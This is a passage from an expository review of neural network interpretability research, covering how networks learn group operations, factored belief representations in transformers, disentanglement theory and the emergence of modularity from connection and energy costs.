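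In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, the traces of the sign and standard representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the output scores. The neurons also divided cleanly, with 7 for the sign representation, 119 for the standard representation and 2 that never switched on. They found similar patterns in networks trained on seven groups, but the set of representations varied with the random start, so knowing the possible solutions doesn't tell us which one a particular network has learned.

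Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment on permutations of five and six items and reached a different conclusion. Their explanation uses subgroups, which are smaller groups inside the group, and cosets, which are shifted copies of a subgroup. Among the permutations of five items, for example, the 24 that leave the fifth item in place form a subgroup. Following each of them with a swap of the first and fifth places gives a coset, made up of the 24 permutations that move the fifth item to first place.

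One neuron in their account helps to determine whether the combined permutation moves the fifth item to first place. It does if the permutation applied first moves the fifth item to some place $j$ and the other permutation moves whatever is in place $j$ to first place. The neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 from one permutation, depending on the place, and the negative of the corresponding number from the other. These two inputs add to zero only when the places match. A second neuron with all the signs reversed detects the negative sums that ReLU would discard. Twenty-five such tests, one for each combination of item and place, are enough to identify the result without multiplying matrices.

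The accounts are hard to separate because they predict many of the same measurements. A neuron that responds only to cosets also appears concentrated on particular irreducible representations, and Stander and colleagues prove that counting shared cosets can produce scores that correlate with the traces. The accounts differ about the middle of the network, where Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication except for the sign representation, whose matrices are single numbers. They also found that nearly all neurons took a few distinct values that lined up with cosets, which the matrix account doesn't predict.

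Stander and colleagues' interventions support the coset account, some more strongly than others. Flipping the sign of one permutation's contribution cut accuracy to zero, while flipping both left it at 100%, as expected from the cancellation. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss, which they also count as evidence against the matrix account. However, this improvement is weak evidence for cosets, because the modulo-23 networks also improved under the same swap, and since 23 is prime, their group has no subgroups that could provide useful cosets.

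An informal 2026 experiment by a newcomer to the field compared two groups of 104 elements whose representations have identical traces but whose subgroups differ. A probe could often read the coset of the answer from the trained transformers, but it did no better than a reference built from the irreducible representations the networks already used. A repeat with fully connected networks also found no clear advantage for cosets.

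This result counts against extra coset information, but it doesn't show that the networks multiply matrices. The probes covered only normal subgroups, whose left and right cosets coincide, while the main circuits that Stander and colleagues describe use subgroups that aren't normal. The measurements were also correlational. The coset directions filled the network's 64 dimensions, so it was impossible to remove only the coset information or to remove everything else. One measure of matrix structure differed between the groups, but in the opposite direction to the prediction. The dispute remains open even though the network has only one hidden layer and mathematicians understand the task completely.

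### Why training finds these features

One theoretical explanation uses the margin, the gap between the scores of the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer. If the total size of the weights is limited, a solution with a larger margin makes better use of them. Morwani and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, analyse modular addition this way. They measure the size of the weights with a non-standard formula, and they describe the best solutions but do not show how ordinary training reaches them.

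Marchetti and colleagues offered another explanation in 2024. They showed that invariance under a finite group can force a network's weights to reproduce that group's Fourier transform, which generalises splitting a signal into frequencies. This explains why different networks would learn the same features. But the result assumes invariance, so it can't explain why a network would learn the symmetry.

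A third line of work studies how networks change during training. In the analysis of modular addition by He and colleagues, every neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies, and one frequency grows faster than the rest until the others hardly matter. It tends to be one that is strong at the start and whose angles in the input and output weights already nearly agree then. Different neurons start with different mixtures, so a wide network ends up with many frequencies.

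*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the argument to every finite group. It proved that each neuron almost surely settles on one irreducible representation, together with its complex conjugate. The proof covers two-layer networks with a squaring activation function and very small initial outputs. Training uses the complete table of answers and adjusts the directions of the weights before their overall scale. For groups in which the order of composition matters, the evidence that the whole network then answers correctly is experimental.

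The proof also shows that each neuron uses its representation through a "rank-one" pattern, which picks out a single combination of the matrix's entries. This doesn't settle the dispute over cosets, because a coset neuron can have a rank-one pattern too. The five values in the coset neuron above, 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, sum to zero, and a neuron with such values has a rank-one pattern in the standard representation.

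This proof doesn't use weight decay, though it does restrict the weights in another way, by fixing the length of each neuron's weights. So weight decay isn't always necessary for the features to form. It matters in grokking because some of the data are missing from training, which allows a network to fit every training example by memorising it. He and colleagues leave the case of missing data open.

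The training conditions may also affect which representations appear. In these experiments, more neurons learned the larger representations, because those start out stronger under random initialization. But the largest representation never appeared in the 50 permutation networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained with weight decay on part of the table. The set-ups differ in too many ways to say weight decay caused this.

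Modular addition may also be unusually easy to explain. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that some other modular operations have no known formula to look for in a trained network, and that the measure that best tracks grokking differs between addition and multiplication.

### Before the network generalises

Test accuracy changes suddenly in grokking, but the network changes more gradually. Nanda and colleagues tracked the circle mechanism by measuring the loss with only the five key frequencies present, then with only those five missing. They identified three phases, in the first of which the network memorised the training pairs, over about 1,400 passes. It then built the circle mechanism until about pass 9,400, while its test loss barely moved. Over the next 4,600 passes, weight decay removed the memorised solution.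 Test accuracy did not jump until this last phase.

The 2026 study of modular addition by He et al. also found three stages, but divided them differently. They trained on 75% of the pairs modulo 23. While the network was memorising, each neuron already had a leading frequency, mixed with others that helped fit the training data. The network could also answer swapped versions of the pairs it had seen, since its architecture ignores input order, but it failed on all other unseen pairs. In the second stage, the leading frequencies kept growing while weight decay pruned the rest, and test loss fell sharply. In the last stage, weight decay was the main force and accuracy slowly approached 100%.

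Both studies conflict with a strict version of the "lazy-to-rich" account, in which a network first fits the data using nearly fixed features and only starts to learn new ones when it groks. The disagreement is about when the features begin to change. Fixed features alone don't seem to be enough for grokking, since *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) reports that models with fixed random features don't grok modular tasks.

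In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) studied the final layer of weights, the readout, separately from the activity that feeds it. They measured how many random dimensions they had to keep for the activity for different answers to remain separable, with a lower number meaning a better-organised representation. They tested modular addition, permutations and a task that asks whether a hidden set of inputs contains an odd or even number of minus signs. Across tasks and architectures, roughly 5% to 50% of the representation's improvement on test data came before test accuracy began to rise. During that period, updates to the readout favoured the training examples, so the readout did not yet use the improved representation in a way that generalised.

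Delayed generalisation doesn't always come from this process. Chou and colleagues re-examined a reported case of grokking on handwritten digits. The original training setup multiplied the initial weights by more than four and used only 1,000 of the 60,000 available images. The representation got worse before test accuracy rose, and the delay disappeared under standard training. So a late jump in accuracy doesn't by itself show that a network has discovered a symmetry.

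### Does using several circles count as fracture?

Gradient descent is much more likely to find a symmetry when learning modular addition than when learning to draw a skull. The task is the group operation itself, so a network that learns the symmetry has learned the whole task. The data also cover the group densely. With 30% of the pairs modulo 113, each number appears as the first input in about 34 training examples, whereas Perin and Deny removed every example of one digit in one pose. Weight decay also favours a compact rule over memorised answers, while the skull network's loss measured only the error in each pixel. Language models learn arithmetic alongside many other tasks and can rely on a collection of heuristics instead, as a later section describes.

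Even the successful network computes each sum several times, once for each frequency. All the frequencies contribute to the same sum, and each applies one rule to every number, so altering the circle for frequency 14 would change the scores across the whole addition table. The output gets a wide margin only when all the frequencies are combined. This slightly resembles the fractured network, but that network adds separately in calculus and in physics.

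The boundary is less clear in the two-layer networks, because each frequency is strong for some pairs of inputs and weak for others. A network with few frequencies might depend on one for some pairs and on another for the rest. It would then be partly fractured, even though each circle was perfectly symmetric. One could test this by removing a frequency and checking whether the errors cluster at particular differences between $a$ and $b$.

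A clearer case of fracture occurs halfway through grokking, when the transformer has both a general rule for addition and a memorised solution that works only for the training pairs. Improving one wouldn't improve the other, and the training loss can't show that both are there. In this task, continued training with weight decay removes the memorised solution.

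## Separate subspaces for separate causes

Modular addition involves a single group, but most data vary in several ways at once. An object in a video can move, turn and change colour, each independently of the others. Mathematicians describe this with a product of groups, in which each transformation is a list with one entry per group and no entry affects the others. When transformations split up like this, a network could represent each source of variation in its own subspace.

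Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) formally defined this idea in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*. "Disentangled" is the usual term in image research for roughly what "factored" means here.

### When the world's transformations split

Their example is a grid containing one object, which can move horizontally, move vertically or change colour. Each kind of change forms a cycle, because an object that leaves one edge of the grid reappears at the opposite edge and the colours run in a circle. The network's representation of the grid must be equivariant, but in a looser sense than before, since the activity may change by any consistent rule. It must also split into subspaces, $Z = Z_x \oplus Z_y \oplus Z_c$, so that horizontal moves affect only $Z_x$, vertical moves only $Z_y$ and colour changes only $Z_c$. The subspaces can have any number of dimensions and needn't line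 up with single units, so the basis problem doesn't arise.

In the stricter, linear version of the definition, each change must act on its subspace as a fixed matrix. Suppose the horizontal position corresponds to an angle $\alpha$ on one circle and the colour to an angle $\beta$ on another. Two codes with four numbers each are

$$(\cos\alpha,\ \sin\alpha,\ \cos\beta,\ \sin\beta)$$

and

$$(\cos\alpha\cos\beta,\ \cos\alpha\sin\beta,\ \sin\alpha\cos\beta,\ \sin\alpha\sin\beta).$$

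In both codes, a fixed matrix describes each move and each colour change, but only the code without products is disentangled. In the product code, a colour change generally alters all four numbers, and no choice of axes gives a subspace that changes with colour alone. The modular addition network forms products like these in its middle layer, which suits a task that needs only the sum of the two angles.

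Higgins and colleagues also trained an autoencoder on pictures of the grid, using a method designed to encourage disentangling. The autoencoder learned roughly separate coordinates for the two positions and the colour, but it represented each along a line instead of a circle, so it did not capture that all three are cyclic.

In three dimensions, turns about the $x$, $y$ and $z$ axes have to share one subspace. If each turn affected only its own subspace, their order couldn't make a difference, but it does. An arrow that points up along $z$ ends up along the negative $y$ axis if it is turned 90 degrees about $x$ and then 90 degrees about $y$. In the opposite order, the same turns leave it along the positive $x$ axis. The object's colour can still have a separate subspace.

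The definition applies only once someone has chosen how to split the group, and some choices are odd. If the grid has as many colours as columns, "move right and shift the colour by one step" and "shift the colour by one step" also generate two independent cycles. A representation that stores the column $x$ and the difference $c - x$ between colour and column is disentangled with respect to that split, although moving the object changes both numbers. A single cycle can split too. Six positions amount to a cycle of two combined with a cycle of three, because the remainders after dividing by 2 and by 3 identify the position. (Higgins and colleagues give a cycle of four as an example, but it doesn't split. In a product of two cycles of two, repeating any step twice leads back to the start.)

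They assume that the world has a natural split and suggest that an agent could discover it by acting and noticing what stays the same. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) makes the stronger claim that this interaction is necessary.

### What unlabelled examples can't settle

There is a good reason to doubt that passive observation is enough. Suppose the pictures in a dataset depend on two independent quantities, $z_1$ and $z_2$, which follow the same bell curve. Now define

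$$a = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad b = \frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The variables $a$ and $b$ are also independent and follow the same bell curve. If they were the real causes, they would produce the same pictures, equally often, as $z_1$ and $z_2$. Someone who sees only the pictures therefore can't tell which pair is real, and a representation that gives each member of one pair its own coordinate mixes the members of the other pair together.

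Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a general version. For any two or more independent continuous quantities, there are infinitely many ways to mix them so that every new quantity depends on every old one while the overall distribution stays the same. The result isn't limited to bell curves, because one can convert other distributions to bell curves, rotate them and convert back.

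The theorem rules out any method that is guaranteed to find the true factors from unlabelled examples, whatever the world is like. A learner may still succeed in a particular kind of world if its built-in tendencies suit that world. Locatello and colleagues say the task may be possible in practice, but only with assumptions about both the model and the data. The proof also doesn't cover learners that have labels, take actions of their own, or use the order in which examples arrive.

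To see how much those tendencies matter, they trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets. The method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. The method and the strength of its penalty together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random start. They also did not find a reliable way to pick out the good runs without labels. When they chose settings using one dataset and score and applied them to a different dataset and score, the resulting model matched or beat a randomly chosen one only 55% of the time.

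In the bell-curve example, time order can distinguish the original pair, $z_1$ and $z_2$, from $a$ and $b$. If $z_1$ drifts slowly and $z_2$ jumps about, then $a$ and $b$ each combine slow drift with jumps, and a learner that has to predict the next observation has a reason to track the original pair. This is one reason the theorem doesn't contradict Shai and colleagues' results with sequences.

### Five processes and one stream of tokens

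Three of the five hidden processes in the data are hidden Markov models, which move among hidden states at random and emit outputs that depend on the state. Each has three states and three possible outputs. At every step in the basic experiment, the model stays in its current state with probability 0.7 or moves to one of the other two with probability 0.15 each. It then emits the output that matches its new state with probability 0.6, or one of the other two outputs with probability 0.2 each. The other two processes have four possible outputs each and follow rules from quantum physics, but three numbers are again enough to describe what an observer knows about each process. Every combination of the five outputs has its own token, so there are $3^3 \times 4^2 = 432$ tokens.

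To predict the next token as well as possible, a network needs whatever the past tokens reveal about the future. Shai and colleagues call this the predictive vector. For a three-state process, it's the list of probabilities that the process is in each state. Suppose all three start at one third. If the process then emits the output that matches state 1, the probabilities become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If it emits the same output again, they become about 0.73, 0.13 and 0.13. The general update is

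$$\eta \leftarrow \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where $\eta$ is the predictive vector, written as a row, and the matrix $T^{(x)}$ holds the chance of each move combined with the chance of then emitting $x$. Dividing by the sum of the new entries makes them add up to one. For this reason, two free numbers are enough for each process.

The network could keep track of all five processes together or separately. A joint representation has an entry for every combination of the five three-number descriptions, while a factored one has a separate vector for each process:

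$$\text{joint: } 3^5 - 1 = 242 \text{ dimensions}, \qquad \text{factored: } 5 \times (3-1) = 10 \text{ dimensions}$$

A linear probe would do equally well on a joint or a separate representation, since adding up the right entries of the joint vector gives the separate vectors. We can tell the two apart by how many dimensions the activity fills.

### When separate beliefs are enough

The factored representation is much smaller, but it can't record links between the processes. Suppose two coins always land the same way up, so that heads-heads and tails-tails each have probability one half. Taken separately, each coin is fair. Someone who keeps only those two facts and multiplies them gets the wrong answer for every pair:

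| Coins | True probability | Rebuilt from separate beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Heads, tails | 0 | 1/4 |
| Tails, heads | 0 | 1/4 |
| Tails, tails | 1/2 | 1/4 |

If the coins are fair and unrelated, each pair really does have probability one quarter, and separate beliefs lose nothing.

The exact requirement is conditional independence. Once the observer has taken the tokens so far into account, learning the state of one process must reveal nothing more about the others. For hidden states $s_1, \dots, s_5$, this means

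$$P(s_1, \dots, s_5 \mid \text{tokens}) = \prod_{n=1}^{5} P(s_n \mid \text{tokens})$$

Shai and colleagues prove that if the joint belief starts as a product of one belief per process, and the matrix for each token is also a product of one matrix per process, then the joint belief keeps this form after every new token. Each process's belief can therefore be updated separately. The researchers also prove that, for beliefs of this form, the map from the joint representation to the factored one is linear and loses no information.

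Processes can influence one another and still be conditionally independent, provided the tokens reveal the influence. For example, the visible result of one coin might decide which of two biased coins is tossed next. An observer who sees both results can still update a separate belief about each. Conversely, an observation can link an observer's beliefs about unrelated causes. If someone tosses two fair coins and says only that they match, the observer's beliefs are exactly those in the table.

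Unrelated causes are not enough to produce separate subspaces, because the observations must also keep beliefs about those causes independent. In the experiments without noise, every token unambiguously identifies all five outputs. Words are more ambiguous. For example, a short reply might come from an angry writer or a busy one, so evidence that the writer was busy makes anger less likely.

### What the transformers learned

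The main transformer has four layers and passes 120 numbers per token, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. Shai and colleagues trained it on sequences of eight tokens and tested three kinds of data: independent processes, processes linked in a chain, and data that don't factor exactly.

With independent processes, about 100 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in activity at the start of training. The number fell below the factored prediction early in training, then rose and levelled off at 11. A joint representation would have needed 135. Linear regression also recovered the predictive vectors of all five processes. Training did not use weight decay, which drove grokking in modular addition, so this structure doesn't depend on it.

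The main network had only 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint representation, which needs 242. A wider network with 480 dimensions is therefore the more important test, and its activity also settled near the factored prediction. Longer sequences of 33 and 101 tokens made no meaningful difference.

To find the subspace for each process, the researchers fixed the outputs of the other four, varied the remaining one and applied principal component analysis to the activity. By the end of training, the dimensions of the five subspaces added up to 14 and their combined space had 12, so they shared few directions. Shai and colleagues use this count to test whether the subspaces are orthogonal, but their direct measure of overlap is better evidence, because subspaces can share no directions without being orthogonal. Overlap fell sharply for all ten pairs of processes when measured in the two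 strongest directions of each subspace, but the weaker directions continued to overlap.

The separation starts in the embedding, which assigns each token its initial vector. After training, the embedding had about 12 important directions, the number needed to record the outputs separately, with two dimensions for each three-output process and three for each four-output process. The network must have learned this structure from which tokens tended to follow which.

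In the chained experiment, each process's output selected the rules for the next process. This made the processes dependent but still conditionally independent, and the activity again collapsed to about 10 dimensions. The check matters because a network that could separate only unrelated processes would be of little use for language.

The last kind of data came from the original five independent processes, but with probability $\varepsilon$ the researchers replaced a token with a random one. An observer can't tell which tokens are real, and this links the beliefs. Suppose a token, if real, would give each of two processes a probability of 0.9 of being in state 1, and if random would leave both at 0.5. If the two cases are equally likely, the probability that both processes are in state 1 is

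$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9^2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5^2) = 0.53$$

Each process alone has a probability of 0.7, and multiplying these gives only 0.49. The factored representation leaves out the difference.

Even so, at every noise level up to 50%, the activity first collapsed to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps. With up to 5% noise, it stayed close to the result without noise. With more noise, it later spread into additional dimensions, and the predictions improved. This result is the basis for Shai and colleagues' claim that transformers have a built-in preference for factoring.

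The order of events is clear, but it has a more modest explanation. Separate beliefs probably provide most of the improvement in prediction, while links between processes provide small corrections, and training often picks up large effects first. The 95% threshold could also hide some joint information, because the links are weak when noise is rare, and a network could represent them in directions that contribute little to the total variation.

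Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a summary forward, also showed the effect, though it seems to be strongest in transformers. A plain 32-unit recurrent network needed 10 dimensions to reach 95%, while a 64-unit one needed about 16. A 32-unit LSTM also spread its activity more widely. Even when a recurrent network was large enough to hold the joint representation, what it learned was closer to the factored one.

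### Why training might separate causes

One possible reason is that the network must perform many tasks that depend on the same few hidden quantities. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2025) studies a learner that receives a series of noisy, distorted measurements of a hidden point and must classify which side of several lines the point lies on, all at once. In the paper's example, the coordinates are amounts of food and water, and each line represents a different trade-off between them.

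They proved that any learner that gives the correct probabilities must encode an estimate of the point itself, provided there are at least as many lines as coordinates and the lines face in enough different directions. The probabilities reveal distances. If the learner is only 50% sure, its estimate lies on the line, and the further away the estimate is, the surer the learner becomes. For measurements with noise $\sigma$ and an average $\mu$ after $t$ steps, the probability for line $i$ is

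$$\hat{y}_i = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{t}\,(c_i \cdot \mu - b_i)}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve, $c_i$ is the direction at right angles to the line (with length 1) and $b_i$ is the line's offset. In two dimensions, the signed distances to two lines that aren't parallel fix the point. The noise is essential, because without it every answer would be a plain yes or no with no information about distance.

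Under the theorem, the estimate can also be read out linearly, to a good approximation, when the output function is S-shaped. The researchers tested this on recurrent networks with two hidden coordinates. A linear readout fitted to points from three quarters of the plane explained 96% of the variation in the remaining quarter, compared with 97% for a readout fitted to points from the whole plane. When there were many more tasks than coordinates, the coordinates also occupied nearly perpendicular directions. Transformers reached this arrangement with fewer tasks.

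Predicting the probabilities of 432 tokens is a bit like answering many such questions at once, so the result may help explain why the five processes were so easy to read out. However, the result assumes that the learner already gives optimal answers and doesn't show that training will produce them. It also doesn't identify the natural parts. If the lines face in random directions, the plane has no special axes, and any two perpendicular mixtures of food and water are as well separated as food and water themselves. This is the same ambiguity as in the bell-curve example.

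Another possible reason is that gradient descent tends to learn simple solutions first. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) measure a solution's simplicity by how few units a network would need to produce the same outputs, where a unit can be a neuron, a convolutional filter or an attention head. They show that a wide network can behave like a narrow one for a while. For example, two neurons with identical weights receive identical updates, so they keep acting as one.

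The mechanism is easiest to see in a two-layer linear network that starts with very small weights. The weights along each pattern of correlation between inputs and targets grow at first like $e^{st}$, where $s$ is the pattern's strength. With patterns of strength 3 and 1, the weights for the stronger grow a thousandfold in the time the weights for the weaker grow tenfold. The network therefore learns a nearly one-dimensional solution and pauses near a saddle, a point where the loss is flat but some directions still lead down, before it learns the next pattern.

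This fits the noisy experiments fairly well, if the separate beliefs are the strong patterns and the links between them are weak. It also fits the early dip below 10 dimensions. But the detailed theory covers two-layer networks with small starting weights, and Zhang and colleagues note that the same architectures can learn smoothly, without stages, from other starting weights. Shai and colleagues used four-layer transformers whose activity was spread over about 100 dimensions at the start. The theory also explains the small number of dimensions better than it explains their division into one perpendicular subspace per process.

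### From subspaces to mechanisms

Finding five separate subspaces doesn't mean the network has five separate mechanisms. One attention head could update several beliefs at once, writing each into its own subspace, and several heads could contribute to a single belief.

In the experiment with independent processes, the three hidden Markov models followed identical rules. The network could have used one updating mechanism for all three, or learned the same rules three times, like the networks that learned two adders. The factored geometry fits both possibilities. Shai and colleagues take the structure in the embedding as a sign that later layers use the subspaces, but they measured the activity without changing one belief to see whether only the matching predictions changed.

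In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) also observe that earlier work on beliefs in transformers hasn't always included such interventions. Their experiment includes them, but has only one hidden cause at a time. The cause is either plus or minus, and each of two effects matches it with a fixed probability. There are three contexts, each with its own tokens and its own probability (0.7, 0.8 or 0.9). If the probability is 0.8 and both effects are plus, the odds that the cause is plus are 16 to 1. If the effects disagree, the odds are even.

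In one context, the network was never trained to predict the cause after seeing both effects, so it had to combine the two pieces of evidence the way it had learned to in the other contexts. Its predictions there were much less accurate than on familiar cases but far better than a random baseline. Inside the network, plus and minus differed along a direction that the contexts shared, and altering the belief changed later predictions as Bayes' rule requires. These results are evidence that one mechanism served several contexts, and the geometry of the subspaces alone can't provide such evidence. Each network had only 4,051 parameters.

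The number of causes also matters. A network with 120 dimensions has plenty of room for five processes. Shai and colleagues argue that large language models would be under even more pressure to factor, because a joint representation of everything they need to track could never fit. That is plausible, but even a network with 4,096 dimensions has room for at most 2,048 perpendicular two-dimensional subspaces. If language has more hidden causes than that, some subspaces will have to overlap, as in superposition.

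### Models trained on natural data

Nobody has yet repeated the full test on natural text, largely because nobody knows the true hidden causes of a sentence. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, got around this by adding a known cause. As a language model wrote ordinary-looking text, Jerpelea nudged its activity along one of eight directions, with a random process switching the direction from time to time. Jerpelea then trained a smaller model, with 110 million parameters, from scratch on the text.

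A linear probe on the smaller model explained 49% of the variation in the ideal belief about which direction was active. It identified the direction correctly 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer with access to the original model. But a control model, trained on text in which the directions changed in a different order, still reached 41%. Most of the result therefore came from recognising traces of the eight directions, and only a little from learning how they followed one another. The experiment also planted only one cause. A test of factoring needs several at once, which Jerpelea leaves to future work.

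In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B, an existing language model with no planted structure. Beliefs about three possibilities fill a triangle, with certainty at the corners, so Levinson looked for groups of sparse-autoencoder directions whose combined activity had a shape of this kind. On a small transformer trained on five processes with 432 tokens, the method recovered all five, with an average $R^2$ of 0.61. In Gemma, it found 13 candidates.

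Ordinary features can also fill a triangle if each is active in a different part of it. Levinson therefore tested whether the position inside the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature in the group. Five of the 13 candidates passed on at least one of two sets of samples, and none of the three control groups made from random features did. One of the five seemed to represent grammatical person (I, you or they). Pushing the activity towards the shape's corners scored 0.42 for changing the text as expected, the highest of any group, but a control group reached 0.36. Levinson calls the findings preliminary. Even if they hold up, they don't show whether different beliefs have perpendicular subspaces, because the tests examined one belief at a time.

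The closest test of that comes from image models. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) examined CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, three families of models trained on large collections of images, the first two with captions. They gave the models sets of images that varied in a few listed properties, such as shape, size, colour and position. For each value of a property, they averaged the representations of all the images with that value. They then measured how well sums of these averages reproduced the representations of whole images.

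The sums explained about 40% to 60% of the variation within the directions relevant to the listed properties, compared with 12% to 42% for an untrained network on the same image sets. Changes in different properties were also closer to perpendicular after training, with an average cosine of 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 without training. So training on natural images moves these models towards separate subspaces, but much of how they represent a combination still isn't the sum of its parts. The researchers also chose the properties in advance, so the test can't show whether the models divide images up in some other way.

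## Separate groups of neurons for separate jobs

A network can represent independent causes in perpendicular subspaces even when every neuron contributes to all of them. In a stricter arrangement, each job has its own neurons. Engineers usually build machines from separate parts so that they can repair one without disturbing the rest, and brains also contain specialised groups of cells. Ordinary training doesn't reliably produce such groups, but several pressures do when researchers add them to training or to simulated evolution.

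### Wiring and function

A network has structural modularity if its units form groups with dense or strong connections inside them and few or weak connections between them. It has functional modularity if each group does one job, which the deletion test checks.

Modular wiring and separate jobs can each occur without the other. Suppose the two halves of a network have no connections between them, but both receive the whole input, and the output averages their answers. The wiring is fully modular, yet both halves may be doing the same work. Now suppose two units in one group always have equal activity, and every unit in another group receives the first with a weight of 1 and the second with a weight of −1. The two groups have many connections between them, but the contributions cancel, so the groups work independently.

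The usual score for wiring is called $Q$. Huizinga and colleagues used it to score Picbreeder networks. For a network with $m$ connections and a proposed division into groups,

$$Q = \sum_c \left[\frac{L_c}{m} - \left(\frac{d_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

where $L_c$ is the number of connections inside group $c$, and $d_c$ is the group's degree, found by counting the connections at each of its units and adding up the counts. The first term is the share of connections inside the group. The squared term is the share one would expect there if the same units had the same number of connections each, but with random partners.

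Take two triangles joined by one connection. There are seven connections in all, so $m=7$. Each triangle has three connections inside it. Two of its units have two connections and the third has three, so its degree is 7. The score is

$$Q = 2\left[\frac{3}{7} - \left(\frac{7}{14}\right)^2\right] \approx 0.36$$

Putting all six units in one group gives a score of 0. Splitting them into three pairs, with the two units linked by the joining connection as the middle pair, gives only 0.08. Researchers who don't know the groups in advance search for the division with the highest score.

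For a trained network, the score usually uses the absolute values of the weights instead of the count of connections. It therefore can't detect cancellation between positive and negative weights, and it doesn't show what any group does.

### Goals that change and connections that cost

In 2005, Kashtan and Alon proposed that modules arise when goals keep changing but share the same subproblems. One of their test systems is a simulated retina with eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each side count as objects. The goal can be to report whether both sides contain an object or whether at least one side does. When the goal switches, a network with a separate detector for each side only has to change how it combines the two answers, while a network without separate detectors may have to change nearly everything. In their simulations, switching between such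 goals produced modular networks, and a constant goal produced non-modular ones that adapted more slowly.

Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, used a mathematically solvable model of the idea to explain why changing goals can also make evolution much faster. The main doubt is how often real environments change in this way. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010), in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, offered an alternative that doesn't need changing goals. In their account of gene networks, a single genotype has to produce new patterns of activity under new conditions while preserving the old ones. Modules arise because they keep the new patterns from interfering with the old.

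Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, found that modules can evolve under one unchanging goal if connections are penalised. They evolved small networks for the retina task, with the goal fixed at "objects on both sides". In 50 runs, selection depended only on performance. In another 50, it also favoured a low total of squared connection lengths, though this second objective influenced only a quarter of the selection decisions. Each run lasted 25,000 generations.

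| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median $Q$ | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |

The last row comes from a follow-up that started only with networks that already performed perfectly, so the difference in speed isn't just due to differences in starting performance. The reverse change, from "either" to "both", took 12 generations with a connection cost and about 220 without one.

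Clune and his co-workers also searched for the best-performing network at every combination of modularity and amount of wiring, meaning the number or length of connections. Networks with perfect scores existed almost everywhere, including among heavily wired, non-modular networks, so selecting for performance alone created no pressure to evolve away from these. The high-performing networks with the least wiring were modular. Making mutations delete connections ten times as often as they added them did not produce modularity, so frequent deletions weren't enough, and selection had to favour networks with fewer or shorter connections.

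However, networks in these experiments can have a high $Q$ without a division of labour. Clune and colleagues also evolved networks to detect whether any four pixels were on, a task that needs information from the whole retina and doesn't divide into a left and a right job. The connection cost raised $Q$ there too, though less than on the divisible task. Among randomly generated networks, those with lower connection costs also tended to have higher $Q$. Part of the rise in $Q$ therefore comes from sparsity alone. Better evidence for a division of labour is that left and right inputs ended up in different modules, and that in 39% of runs one unit computed the left-hand answer perfectly and another computed the right-hand answer perfectly.

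Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found that a connection cost also led to modules arranged in a hierarchy. Networks without the cost did not become hierarchical, even on a hierarchical task. Picbreeder had no connection cost, which may be why its networks were barely more modular than random relatives.

### When sharing a neuron uses more energy

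Another explanation for separate groups is a penalty on activity rather than on connections. As the example of an object's size and angle showed, separate units can use less energy than mixed ones when activity can't be negative, provided the joint range of the quantities is square enough. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) worked out exactly when this happens in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*. They studied a layer that encodes several quantities as weighted sums plus constants, from which a later layer must recover the quantities perfectly by the same kind of calculation. The best code minimizes average squared activity plus a penalty on squared weights. Whittington and colleagues had proved in 2023 that the best code gives each quantity its own units if the quantities are statistically independent, but Dorrell and colleagues found that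 independence isn't necessary.

Two small datasets show how the range matters. In both, two quantities $s_1$ and $s_2$ range from −1 to 1, average zero and have no correlation. One dataset contains the four corners of a square, and the other contains four points in a diamond. A separate code uses the units $s_1$ and $s_2$, and a mixed code uses $(s_1+s_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(s_1-s_2)/\sqrt{2}$, each with the smallest constant that keeps it from going negative:

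| Combinations that occur | Energy of separate code | Energy of mixed code |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 4 | 6 |
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 3 | 2 |

The mixed code needs larger constants than the separate code in the square, because both quantities can reach their minimum at once. It needs smaller constants than the separate code in the diamond, where they can't.

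For two quantities with averages of zero, the best code is modular if and only if

$$\left(\min\,[w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2]\right)^2 + 2w_1w_2\langle s_1 s_2\rangle > (w_1 \min s_1)^2 + (w_2 \min s_2)^2$$

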